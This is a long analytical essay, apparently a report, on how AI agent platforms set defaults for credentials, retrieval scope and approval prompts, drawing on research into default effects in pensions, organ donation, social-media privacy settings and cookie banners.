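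If the furniture shop's HR manager connects the agent to the HR drive with a personal account and shares the agent with all staff, the permission filter removes only what the manager can't open, which is probably nothing on that drive. Every employee can then search the drive with the manager's rights, and nothing in the chat shows this. Microsoft's guidance gives no figures on how often such oversharing happens, so the case for a narrower default is based on how the systems work rather than on incident counts.

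Administrators can prevent this in Copilot Studio with a control that blocks builders' credentials. It became generally available on 25 August 2026 and is off by default, according to the notice that itelio reposted. When an administrator turns it on, every tool of every agent in the affected part of the organisation switches at once to the end user's account. Users then have to sign in to services they may never have opened directly, and agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is there to sign in.

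That disruption is a good reason not to impose the block on agents already in use. It is a weaker reason to leave the block off in new environments, which have no working agents to break. The control applies to whole environments, so Microsoft could have turned it on only in new ones, much as its August change to Agent Builder affected only new agents. Some builders would then have had to ask for an exception before setting up a background agent, but an administrator would have known about each one.

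In Slack, OpenAI requires every app to use a shared connection, which removes the choice. The builder can set the agent to respond to every message in a channel or only when someone mentions it, but either way the people in the channel use the same account. Adding a contractor to the channel can therefore give them access to the HR drive without anyone changing the drive's permissions. OpenAI advises builders who use a personal account to choose a trusted channel containing only company employees.

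OpenAI's action constraints do not filter what an app returns, so a constraint is safer if it specifies what the agent may open. If the HR agent may read only the leave policy, it cannot reach the manager's other files. Forbidding certain search words would not keep those files out of reach, because nobody can list every search that might return something private.

Uploading a file can have the same effect as sharing an account. A file that stays in SharePoint keeps its access list, so Agent Builder leaves it out of answers to people who can't open it. If the person building the agent uploads a copy from a laptop instead, anyone who can use the agent can get information from it, unless the file has a sensitivity label that restricts access. The two methods look much the same to someone adding a spreadsheet.

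An agent can also have its own account. The service accounts that OpenAI recommends work this way, and so does Autopilot, an always-on agent that Microsoft began offering to early-access customers in November 2026. Each Autopilot has its own identity and a named manager, and the IT department can limit its access or block it. An agent with its own account can work overnight without using anyone else's permissions. If many people share the agent, though, its account still has to have no more access than the person among them with the least.

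### The leave question under three scopes

Suppose the current handbook allows the warehouse worker five paid days to care for a parent. In October the HR manager emailed all staff that warehouse workers could take two more days until the end of January. An old handbook in another folder lists three days. A shift supervisor also keeps a rota that records why people were away, and once shared it through a link that anyone in the company can open.

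| What the agent searches | What it gets right | What it misses or gets wrong | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy folder, with the worker's account | Five days, from the current handbook | The two extra days | Nothing beyond the policies |
| Everything the worker can open | Seven days, if it finds both the handbook and the email | It may use the old handbook and answer three | The reasons for colleagues' absences |
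| Everything the HR manager can open | Seven days, on the same condition | It may use the old handbook or a draft policy that the company never adopted | Colleagues' absences, medical certificates and disciplinary files |

The narrow agent leaves the worker two days short, which is a loss to someone whose father is in hospital. Giving the agent access to the worker's mailbox might fix this, but HR could also save the October notice in the policy folder. A narrow scope works well only if somebody keeps the folder up to date.

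If the agent searches widely using the worker's own account, it might add, as a precedent, that a colleague took ten days last spring while his wife was having chemotherapy. Looking for a precedent is reasonable when someone asks about leave. Using the HR manager's account would let the agent expose much more information but add little to the answer, since the worker could already access the handbook and the email.

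### Why access is not the same as appropriate use

The rota passed the permission filter because the supervisor's link gave every employee access. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which she set out in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book, explains why the disclosure is still wrong. In her theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A flow can break those norms if any one of five things changes: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is or the terms on which it is shared.

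The colleague told the supervisor about his wife's illness so that the supervisor could cover his shifts. When the agent repeats this to a co-worker, the information and the people it concerns are the same, but the recipient is different and the understanding that it was for planning shifts is gone. A file permission covers only who may receive the information, not why the colleague shared it.

A wide search can show the rota's contents to a worker who only wanted to know about their own leave. Before the company had an agent, that worker would have needed to know about the rota and go looking for it. The company should certainly fix the supervisor's link, and one could argue that the link was the mistake and the agent merely revealed it. Microsoft explains that agents built in SharePoint, for example, answer only from sources the user can already open.

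Even when permissions are correct, an agent can draw on information that it shouldn't use for a particular task. An HR officer, for example, needs access to medical certificates to process sick pay. If the same officer asks an agent to compare two candidates for promotion, and the agent searches everything the officer can open, one candidate's medical history could influence the recommendation. Restricting the promotion agent to appraisals and job descriptions would prevent this while leaving the officer with the access needed for sick pay.

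Contextual integrity sometimes favours a wider search. The HR manager sent the October email so that warehouse workers would know about the extra days, and an agent that leaves it out blocks an information flow that everyone involved wanted. The sources should therefore suit the purpose of the task, which sometimes means adding a source.

A vendor can't infer those norms from a list of files, and employees may disagree about them. But a builder who writes "answer questions about leave" has at least stated a purpose, and Agent Builder already uses such descriptions to suggest sources. The builder would still have to check the suggestions, because they could include the supervisor's rota, which is also about leave.

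## How strongly defaults hold, and why

A vendor's default for approvals or retrieval scope applies to an agent only if the builder leaves it alone, and it makes a difference only if the builder would otherwise have ended up with another setting. The retention rate measures how often people leave a default alone, as the share who still have the default value after a given time. The default effect measures how much difference it makes, as how many more people end up with an option when it is the default than when it is not.

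### Retention and effect

Suppose 95 per cent of builders keep "always ask" on a platform where it is the default. If only 5 per cent choose it on an otherwise identical platform whose default is "never ask", the default effect is 90 percentage points. If 90 per cent choose it there, the effect is 5 points. The first platform's records are the same in both cases, so its vendor can't measure the default's effect by counting the builders who kept it.

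The effect has a simple meaning if nobody rejects an option merely because it is the default. In the first case, 5 per cent of builders want "always ask" whatever the default, 5 per cent want "never ask" whatever the default, and 90 per cent take what they are given. In the second case, the shares are 90, 5 and 5. The default effect is the share who take what they are given. With two options, it follows from the two retention rates:

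**effect = retention of A when A is the default + retention of B when B is the default − 100**

That gives 95 + 95 − 100 = 90 in the first case and 95 + 10 − 100 = 5 in the second. On the imaginary platform with 500,000 deployments, 80 per cent (400,000) kept the default for write approvals. If 60 per cent of all deployments (300,000) would have had the same setting under the opposite default, the vendor's choice changed the setting in only 100,000 deployments.

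Measuring the effect therefore requires comparing two groups with different defaults. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) describes two early examples: an online experiment in which people imagined moving to a new state and said whether they would donate their organs, and a study of new employees and a workplace pension. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines firms that raised employees' saving rates by 1 per cent of income each year unless the employees opted out. The last two rows cover firms that already had automatic enrolment.

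| Option | Took it when it was the default (retention) | Took it when it was not | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming an organ donor | 82% | 42% | 40 points |
| Joining a workplace pension | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| Saving more from a set date, first firm | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| Saving more from a set date, second firm | 27% | 2% | 25 points |

Fewer than a third of people at the two firms kept the default, but few of those who did would have raised their rate on that date without it. The default's effect was therefore close to the retention rate, which is the most it could be.

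The organ-donation experiment had a third group, who had to choose without a default, and 79 per cent of them agreed to donate. Agreement was 3 points higher than this when donation was the default and 37 points lower when non-donation was. A vendor that measured a 40-point difference in approvals between two defaults could not tell from that figure alone which default was moving people away from what they would have chosen.

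### Three reasons to leave a setting alone

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework in which defaults influence people for three reasons: changing an option takes effort, people read the default as advice, and people treat it as something they already have. All three can operate at once, but they lead to different predictions for an agent platform.

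Changing a default takes thought as well as clicks. The furniture shop's manager has to find the approval menu, understand what a custom rule is and work out which tools need one. If effort keeps defaults in place, builders will change a setting more often when it is on the set-up screen than three menus down, and most often when it suits them badly. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, reports an experiment with employees in Afghanistan in which enrolling them in a savings account by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, an effect equivalent to that of a 50 per cent matching incentive. The paper attributes this largely to the mental work of thinking through savings scenarios and to present bias, the tendency to give immediate drawbacks too much weight against later benefits. A builder with that bias can intend to review the settings next week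 and still not have done so a year later.

A builder who reads the default as advice assumes that the vendor knows what suits most agents. Builders are then likely to keep defaults when they trust the vendor and change them when they suspect its motives. An administrator might accept a vendor's approval setting but check more carefully a preset that starts usage-based billing. A badly chosen default can also mislead builders who read it as advice. For example, a builder who took Microsoft's "No" for workflow approvals as a recommendation would have learned the opposite of Microsoft's advice.

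The third cause depends on which setting people have already been using. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so once they regard a setting as theirs, they judge the alternatives by what they would give up. The builder of a blank agent has little to give up. But after six months on "never ask", the shop's team would see new prompts as a loss of speed, and after six months on "always ask", they might see the removal of prompts as a loss of protection. A vendor should therefore meet more resistance to changing a setting on existing agents than to changing the default for new ones.

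Pension records help to separate these causes. Choukhmane (2019), in a draft of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, examined 86 US firms that raised an already positive default saving rate, and found that participation fell. Theories in which people cling to what they have, or in which the default pulls their choices towards it, predict the opposite. The effort of changing the rate explains the fall. A worker who would rather save nothing may accept a 3 per cent deduction to avoid that effort, but may opt out at 6 per cent, and will then choose zero because it is as easy to select as 3 per cent.

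The same could happen with approvals. A builder who mildly dislikes prompts may tolerate them before emails and deletions. If the vendor extends them to every write action, that builder may change the setting to "never ask", which removes the useful prompts too. A stricter default could then leave some agents with less protection than a moderate one.

### The average effect and how much it varies

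Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-out with opt-in. The average default effect was d = 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83.

The measure d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes the typical spread within a group. For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues used an arcsine conversion, whose usual form is

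**d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂**

where p₁ is the share who take an option when it is the default and p₂ the share who take it when it is not. The same d can stand for different gaps in percentage points. By this formula, 0.68 could be a rise from 33 to 67 per cent, from 5 to 29 per cent or from 80 to 98 per cent.

Across the 38 yes-or-no results, the average gap was 27 percentage points. A summary from Columbia Business School describes this as "27 percent more often", which is easy to misread as a relative increase. If 40 percent of people take an option when it is not the default, a 27-point gap means that 67 percent take it when it is. A 27 percent increase would raise the figure only to about 51 percent.

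Individual results differed widely. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people took the option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation. Almost two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, which suggests that design details matter a great deal even when the same researchers run the experiments.

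To see why, two trained coders rated how likely each design was to trigger each of the three causes. Effects were larger where people would probably read the default as advice or as the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with the pension evidence, but Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that the experiments hardly varied the difficulty of switching. Chile, by contrast, went from letting people refuse organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. The effort needed varies similarly on agent platforms, where one builder can flip a switch and another has to persuade an administrator, so the null result for effort is weak evidence about them.

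Even after allowing for these causes and for features such as the subject of the choice, Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain only a small part of the variation. A vendor can't use the average of 27 points to predict what will happen to a particular setting.

### The dispute over publication bias

Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies can be too high. In 2022, researchers disputed how much this bias had inflated estimates of the effect of nudges, which change how options are presented but leave people free to choose. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues had averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and got d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, averaging many statistical models of that bias, and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney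 and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got values between −0.01 and 0.08.

These figures are for nudges of every kind. Defaults are "structure" interventions, a group for which Maier and colleagues' estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. They called the evidence for this group undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. Szaszi and colleagues warned against expecting large and consistent effects and named defaults as an exception, but they cited only Jachimowicz and colleagues for the exception, so it adds no independent evidence.

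Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for missing studies themselves and estimated that eight results were missing, mostly large effects. Adding estimates for these raised the average effect to 0.80. They advised caution because such checks can mislead when results vary as much as these do. The default effect is probably real in many settings, but its average size is less certain than the interval of 0.53 to 0.83 implies.

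Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions the corrected averages, noting that 91 per cent of the effects in the Mertens data were positive. A model that puts the average near zero implies nearly as many negative effects as positive ones, with most of the negative ones unpublished. That conclusion assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If most nudges do almost nothing and a few do a lot, the data would look much the same with few studies missing. Even under Maier and colleagues' method, the positive effects average 0.26.

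The same data include a cafeteria that served larger portions on some days, and how much diners ate there is a poor guide to how many builders will open an approval menu. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, similarly argues that averaging such different studies produces a meaningless number. Both criticisms are reasons to test the setting in question rather than rely on any average, corrected or not.

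### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues tested whether some of the variation comes from how long people have to decide. They offered participants an extra 10 cents and the option of giving it to charity, with one answer already selected. Some had two seconds to change it and others had as long as they liked.

Across all the experiments, 78 per cent of people given two seconds to decide donated when donating was the default, and 33 per cent when it was not, a difference of 45 percentage points. With more time, the figures were 61 and 51 per cent, a difference of 10 points. Even without a time limit, people in two of the experiments took only about six seconds on average.

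Two seconds may be too short to read, decide and click, which would leave the default in place whatever the person wanted. In the largest experiment, the effect among people with two seconds was 65 points if they did not know about the limit and 46 if they did. This would make sense if the page moved on before some of them had clicked. White and colleagues doubt this explanation because participants did not report feeling less able to respond. But *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, concludes that people's susceptibility to nudges does not depend on whether they decide automatically or deliberately, so the time limit may have mattered mainly because it stopped people from acting.

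Nearly everyone in the first two experiments could explain which option was preselected. The furniture shop's manager never opened the approval menu, so she spent no time on the decision. If a platform put the setting on the set-up screen and builders spent even six seconds on it, the default effect might shrink a lot, although an approval policy is harder to judge than a 10-cent donation.

### What happens over several years

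Employers' pension records cover years, whereas most experiments last minutes. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) studied how long participants kept the defaults at three US firms with automatic enrolment. About 80 per cent began with both the default saving rate and the default fund, and half still had both after three years. People are less likely to keep a default that suits them badly. In *Automatic Enrollment with a 12% Default Contribution Rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that only 25 per cent of employees were still at that unusually high rate after a year, compared with about half who kept the default in plans with lower rates.

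In their 2024 study, Choi and colleagues examined nine US firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases or both for new employees. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6 per cent of income at four of the firms. The average across all nine firms was also 0.6 per cent, whereas projecting from the first year, as earlier research might have done, gave 2.6 per cent.

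Part of the difference arose because employees without automatic enrolment caught up. They joined later and raised their saving rates faster than colleagues who had started on the default. Many people also changed jobs, and those who left withdrew 42 per cent of their balances in cash.

Others declined the yearly increases. At the five firms with this default, 40 per cent of remaining employees followed it on the first increase date. In a larger set of 21 plans, the share was 43 per cent on the first date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third. Earlier research had put acceptance at 85 per cent, but it mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due, while Choi and colleagues counted people whose saving rate actually went up. A vendor similarly has to choose whether to count the agents that had the default when their builders created them or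 those that still have it when they run.

A popular default can have little effect. Of the four firms that introduced automatic enrolment alone, the one with the highest default rate, 5 per cent, had the smallest effect in the simplest comparison, mainly because its employees already tended to save a lot. Similarly, a vendor that knows its customers well may choose the value that most of them want. It will then see high retention without having changed many decisions.

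In the published version of *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) measured the effect of automatic enrolment on saving at 12 and 36 months, using over 100 US plans and a representative British sample. The gains had shrunk by 36 months, when the average increase in saving was modest, but inequality in saving was still significantly lower.

Choukhmane estimated that a switching cost of about $250 would explain why people stay with a default for as long as they do. In the 2019 draft, this cost covers the paperwork, the attention and the effort of finding the best option. Earlier estimates ran to thousands of dollars because they were based on the assumption that workers who delayed lost the benefits of saving early for good. But workers can make up for much of a late start by saving more afterwards, so they lose less by waiting, and a smaller switching cost is enough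 to explain the delay.

### What carries over to agent platforms

Switching costs apply to agent settings too, although the $250 figure may not. A builder has reason to change a setting when the weekly gain times the number of weeks the agent will run exceeds the cost of the change. In the earlier example, the shop's agent cost $20.00 a week under "always ask", $5.90 under "never ask" and $2.90 if it asked only before emails. If switching to that last setting took $250 of someone's time, the change would pay for itself in about 15 weeks from "always ask" but about 83 weeks from "never ask".

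If customers bear most of the loss, as with the refund emails, a shop that counts only its own costs has no reason to switch away from "never ask". Builders are therefore more likely to correct a default that wastes their own time than one that harms other people.

Some builders and administrators know software far better than most employees know pensions, so choosing settings should take them less mental effort and they should be less inclined to take a default as advice. The nearest evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a meta-analysis, pooled 37 studies of nudges that encouraged clinicians to talk with patients about the aims of their treatment. The odds of such a conversation were about four times as high with a nudge. But a new study could plausibly find odds anywhere from about a third to 47 times the usual level, and none of the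 randomised trials had a low risk of bias. Because the analysis covered nudges in general, it shows that training does not make people immune to nudges, but not how well professionals resist defaults. Many builders on no-code platforms, like the shop's support manager, have no technical training anyway.

Employees might think about a pension default once a year, but an approval prompt can remind people of the setting many times a day. Nothing similar reminds them of a wide retrieval scope, so builders will probably change approval settings more often than retrieval scopes. On OpenAI's platform, though, the end user sees the prompts and only the builder can turn them off, so the builder first has to learn that they are annoying. In Claude Code, the same person often sets up the agent and uses it, so people should abandon the approval default faster.

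**Visible failures.** A bad mistake can prompt a builder to review a setting, but one may not happen for a while. At the invented rates used earlier, 20 write actions a day and one overreach in a thousand, two-thirds of agents would complete their first 20 working days without an overreach. Their builders would reasonably conclude that the default was fine. Some failures stay hidden. A customer who receives the wrong email may complain, but an employee whose medical details appear in a colleague's answer will probably never find out.

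Of the pension findings, the long-run catch-up applies least to agents. A worker who saved too little this year can save more next year, but the shop cannot unsend an email, and changing the approval setting will not restore a deleted file. Even if most builders eventually find the settings they want, the harm from the first months may remain. Each new agent also starts on the default, much as employees in plans with yearly increases return to the starting rate when they change jobs.

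Customers of agent platforms can copy templates, a practice with no close equivalent in pension plans. If a furniture chain sets up one agent and 40 branches copy it, the vendor's records will show 40 retained defaults from a single decision. The vendor could easily overestimate how many people considered the setting.

Copying can also make a correction more worthwhile. Moving from "always ask" to asking only before emails saves $17.10 a week per agent, or $684 a week across 40 branches, so a $250 change to the template would pay for itself in under three days. This is true only if the copies read their settings from the template. If each copy stores its own values, somebody has to edit all 40, and a branch manager acting alone would again need 15 weeks to recover the cost.

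## Whether keeping a default is a choice: evidence from privacy settings

When most customers keep a default, the vendor can argue that they have accepted it, because anyone who objected could have changed it. If so, customers chose the agent platform's balance between speed, safety and privacy as much as the vendor did. The best tests of this argument come from social media settings and cookie banners, where researchers have compared people's settings with what they know and want.

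### From silence to acceptance

The argument makes four assumptions about people who leave a setting alone:

- They know that the setting exists.
- They know its current value.
- They can change it at little cost.
- They would change it if they disagreed with it.

If all four are true of someone, leaving the setting alone shows that they don't object to it. If even one is false, they may object and still do nothing.

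Suppose 1,000 builders start with agents that act without asking, and this default suits 500 of them. If the four assumptions hold for everyone, the other 500 change the setting, and everyone who keeps it agrees with it. But if each assumption holds for only 70 per cent of the builders the default doesn't suit, independently of the other assumptions, only 24 per cent of them (0.7⁴), or 120 builders, change it. The vendor then sees 880 builders keeping the default, which suits only 500 of them, or 57 per cent.

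More generally, if a default suits a share a of people, and a share k of the others change it, the share of keepers whom it suits is

**a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × (1 − k))**

When *k* is close to zero, this is approximately *a*. Nearly everyone keeps the default, and the vendor learns almost nothing about whether they like it.

### Knowing that the setting exists

Charnsethikul, Zunquti and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Media Privacy*, surveyed 541 people about nine privacy settings common on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn, TikTok and Snapchat. Each person looked at a screenshot of each setting on one platform they used and said whether they had seen it before. Eighty per cent had never seen at least one of the settings, and 58 per cent had never seen several.

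Each person answered questions about five to eight settings, so it is not surprising if they had never seen at least one of them. The figures for individual settings are more useful, and they vary widely. Only 2.5 per cent of Facebook users had never seen the setting for who can view their posts, probably because they come across it when they write one. But 41 per cent had never seen Facebook's setting for personalised ads, and 82 per cent of Instagram users had never seen the one that lets other people download their videos. The share of users who had never seen a setting, averaged across each platform's settings, ranged from 25 per cent on Snapchat to 44 per cent on X.

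Users of AI chatbots know even less about the default that lets companies train models on their data. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. In mid-2024, most did not know that companies could train on their data or that they could opt out. In a much smaller study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of ten participants gave no sign of considering privacy while they used an ordinary chatbot, and none took any protective step. When the study added a visible privacy panel, one participant who didn't usually bother with privacy features used it because it was easy to reach.

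### Knowing its value

People can know about a setting and still be wrong about its value. In early 2023, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues used a browser extension to read 18 settings from the Facebook accounts of 195 US users (*Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, 2025). They asked participants what they thought each setting was before showing them its real value. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, and on average they were wrong about 5.74 of the 18.

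Everyone made at least one mistake, but the average already makes that likely. If people had a 32 per cent chance of being wrong about each setting, independently, only about one in 1,000 would get all 18 right. Lowens and colleagues also counted "I don't know" as a mismatch. This makes sense for testing the argument, since people can't have accepted a value they don't know, but it means some mismatches were gaps in knowledge rather than false beliefs.

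Participants often thought their accounts were more private than they were. For instance, 24 per cent wrongly believed that Facebook did not use their relationship status to target ads. Lowens and colleagues had no record of which participants had changed their settings, so some may have been wrong about a setting they had chosen themselves.

In *Analyzing Facebook Privacy Settings* (2011), Liu, Gummadi and colleagues reported that settings matched users' expectations only 37 per cent of the time. They asked 200 Facebook users who should ideally be able to see particular photos, then compared the answers with the real settings of 907 randomly chosen photos. Because the question was about what users wanted, the result is better evidence that settings differed from users' wishes than that users didn't know their settings. Facebook then showed photos to everyone by default. Owners wanted everyone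 to see only 118 (29 per cent) of the 414 photos with that setting.

Changing a photo's setting from the default did not help much, as the new setting matched what the owner wanted 39 per cent of the time. This may be partly because Facebook applied one setting to a whole album, while Liu and colleagues asked about single photos. Still, if a changed setting is weak evidence of what someone wants, an unchanged setting is probably weaker evidence.

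### The cost of changing it

Charnsethikul and colleagues also asked participants to spend about two minutes looking for each of several settings. Seventy-nine per cent either failed to find at least one or rated it difficult. On Facebook, 73 per cent had trouble with the ad setting, which took five clicks to reach. On TikTok, where menu labels were clearer, at most 38 per cent had trouble with any one setting. The participants knew what they were looking for and were paid to look, so people on their own would probably do worse.

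Some defaults have no obvious opt-out. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compares the privacy policies of six chatbot developers, all of which trained on users' chats. OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out, but Google and Meta gave no clear route. Users of Google's and Meta's chatbots who didn't object to training may have had no practical way to do so.

Cookie banners allow a more exact test, because researchers can vary the effort a choice takes. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a visitor, and many sites ask permission to use them for purposes such as advertising. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had 563 US adults install a Chrome extension. It showed its own banner in place of the site's, or added one if the site had none, and passed on the person's answer wherever it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites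 and then browsed as usual for a week. For each new site, the extension picked one of six banner designs at random.

The neutral design had buttons for accepting all cookies, rejecting all but the essential ones and opening the cookie settings. People could also close the banner with an X, which left the website's default in place, and on most US websites that default is to accept all cookies. Other designs left out the "reject all" or "accept all" button, so anyone who wanted that option had to go through the settings.

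| Result | Assigned websites | Ordinary browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all, neutral banner | 65% | 61% |
| Rejected all, neutral banner | 24% | 14% |
| Closed the neutral banner | 8% | 22% |
| Fall in rejection without a "reject all" button | 17.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Fall in acceptance without an "accept all" button | 46 points | 43 points |

Removing the "reject all" button cut rejection on the assigned websites by 74 per cent. Going through the settings instead took about four extra seconds, worth four cents at the average US wage of $36 an hour. By comparison, putting "accept all" at the top or greying out the other buttons raised acceptance by less than four percentage points.

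Perhaps most people who would have rejected cookies didn't care enough to spend four seconds doing it. Or perhaps they didn't realise they still could, since the banner no longer mentioned rejecting. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but it shows that making an option take a few seconds longer can be enough to stop most people from choosing it.

In ordinary browsing, people spent 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner. They visited about 53 websites a week, so a banner on every one would take six and a half minutes of their time, worth roughly $4. As the week went on, people more often closed banners without answering.

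Closing the banner is the nearest equivalent to leaving a setting alone, and most participants misunderstood it. In a closing survey, 52.2 per cent believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, 21.7 per cent believed that it accepted them, and the rest were unsure. People who thought it meant rejecting used the X and the reject button almost interchangeably. Closing the banner accepts cookies on most US websites, so these people were accepting cookies they meant to refuse. Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of people's decisions in ordinary browsing were meant as rejections, roughly twice the share who clicked "reject all" on the neutral banner. Data-protection authorities in France and Luxembourg treat inaction as refusal, while those in Italy and Sweden treat it as indecision.

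Even clicking "accept all" doesn't always mean agreement. When participants explained why they had accepted cookies, 39 per cent mentioned trust in the website, but 22 per cent said it was just easier.

### One choice for every website

Farronato and colleagues also estimated how much better off people would be under different rules. They inferred how much people valued accepting or rejecting cookies from the choices people made, and how much an extra click bothered them from the designs with missing buttons. They then converted that burden into dollars, using the time the click took and each person's household income, and subtracted the losses of people who closed a banner expecting one result and got the other.

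The model sorts people into three types. "Acceptors" (45 per cent) like to share data, "rejectors" (18 per cent) strongly dislike it, and "discerners" (37 per cent) mildly favour it and are more willing to adjust the details. The table shows the estimated benefit per person per week. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| Rule | Average | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
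|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "reject all" button, closing accepts (common in the US) | $2.03 | $2.69 | −$2.63 | $3.43 |
| Neutral banner, closing rejects (the EU norm) | $2.58 | $2.66 | $0.91 | $3.28 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts | $2.65 | $2.92 | −$0.12 | $3.63 |
| Neutral banner, closing accepts and everyone knows it | $2.89 | $3.10 | $0.60 | $3.73 |
| One choice in the browser for all websites | $6.63 | $6.94 | $5.03 | $7.01 |

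A single choice in the browser is worth $3.7 a week more than the best site-by-site banner, mostly because it saves time. To match it, each banner would have to take only 0.64 seconds. In the survey, 62 per cent of participants preferred a browser-level tool and 13 per cent preferred choosing site by site.

With neutral banners, a default of accepting beats a default of rejecting by only 7 cents on average, and that average includes a loss of $1.03 a week for rejectors. A default that suits the majority can therefore be best on average and still leave a minority worse off.

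The estimates are based on the assumptions that people's choices reflect what is good for them, apart from mistakes about what clicking the X does and the influence of a button's position or colour, and that a banner's burden is proportional to the time it takes. They leave out effects on other people's privacy. The paper's description of the model also swaps the share of people who thought closing the banner meant accepting with the share who thought it meant rejecting. If the calculation contains the same error, correcting it would change the figures for banners but not the time saved by a browser setting.

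The model also assumes that everyone makes the browser-level choice. But a browser setting needs a default too, and some people would never open it. If nobody opened it and the default was to accept, the average benefit would still be $5.81, but rejectors would get $0.37 instead of $5.03.

The equivalent on an agent platform would be one approval setting for all of a builder's agents. It would also save time, but it might fit less well. In the cookie experiment, choices varied far more between people than between websites, so most people would lose little by giving every site the same answer. But one builder's agents can differ a great deal, as the earlier example of calendar entries and refund emails showed.

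### Whether people change what they dislike

In the survey by Charnsethikul and colleagues, 92 per cent of participants wanted at least one default to be more private. But the question was about the platform's default rather than the participant's own setting, so some of them may already have changed theirs. To test whether people act on their disagreement with a default, researchers need to show them the setting and see what they do.

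A trial by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, came close to testing whether people who keep a default have chosen it. *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) reports that, between December 2025 and January 2026, 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17 scrolled through an imitation social media feed. After six posts, a message invited them to review their settings for location sharing, contact suggestions and direct messages, all of which started at the most protective value. About 75 per cent of the adults looked at their settings, and 92 per cent of those kept every default. The children's results were almost the same. Warnings and extra confirmation steps made no detectable difference, but so few people changed anything that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

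The people who looked at the settings could see their values and change them in a few clicks, but 92 per cent kept them. Verian's *Adults and Under 18s Trial* (2026), the technical report from the company that ran the experiment, gives a reason to doubt that they all agreed with the settings. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the adults who had left the message protections on said that in real life they wanted strangers to be able to message them. What adults said they wanted made almost no difference to whether they kept the protections. From Verian's figures, about 97 per cent of those who wanted such messages had left the protections on, compared with 98 per cent of those who didn't.

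The imitation platform had no messaging, so participants gained nothing by changing the setting. More of them might have changed it on a real platform. Also, one of the two protections only warned people about group chats with strangers, and someone who welcomes messages might still want that warning. But if participants had too little at stake to change a setting they disagreed with, the 92 per cent can't be evidence that they agreed with it either.

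People can also see a setting's value without understanding it. Verian showed adults three example settings and asked what other people would be able to see or do. Between 60 and 69 per cent answered correctly for each setting, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing yes or no, and 35 per cent got all three right.

### When the default suits people

Many people keep a default because it suits them. Most participants in the cookie experiment accepted all cookies when the banner was neutral, so the usual US default matched what they would have picked. On LinkedIn, where people generally want others to find them, only 12 per cent wanted a more private default for their posts. When Lowens and colleagues showed Facebook users their real settings, average concern was 2.35 out of 5 and almost the same whether or not people already knew what a setting was, so many of the mismatches apparently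 didn't bother them.

Lowens and colleagues reply that low concern may reflect resignation, since most participants wanted more control over their data but doubted they could get it. Average trust in Facebook also fell from 2.88 to 2.48 on a five-point scale during the survey. Both readings could be right, because people can be unconcerned about individual settings and still think less of the company that chose them.

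Someone who visits 53 websites a week may also reasonably decide that cookie banners aren't worth the time. But that person accepts the risk that the default isn't what they expect, and more than half of the participants in the cookie experiment expected the wrong default.

Some people choose a product for its defaults. Someone who installs a browser because it blocks tracking has chosen that setting without opening the settings menu, and so has an administrator who picks an agent platform because it requires approval before every write action.

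Randomly varying the default shows how many people would end up with an option whether or not it was the default. Ofcom did this in an earlier trial, in which 3,500 adults signed up to a mock platform. When the default was to show all types of content, 15 per cent switched to a version that reduced sensitive content. When the reduced version was the default, 42 per cent kept it. If those were the only two options and nobody rejected one merely because it was the default, 15 per cent wanted the reduced version regardless, 58 per cent wanted all content regardless and 27 per cent would have kept either default.

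So about two-thirds of the 85 per cent who kept "all content" would have ended up with it under either default, compared with only about a third of the 42 per cent who kept the reduced version. Keeping the default was therefore fairly good evidence of a preference for "all content" but poor evidence of a preference for the reduced version.

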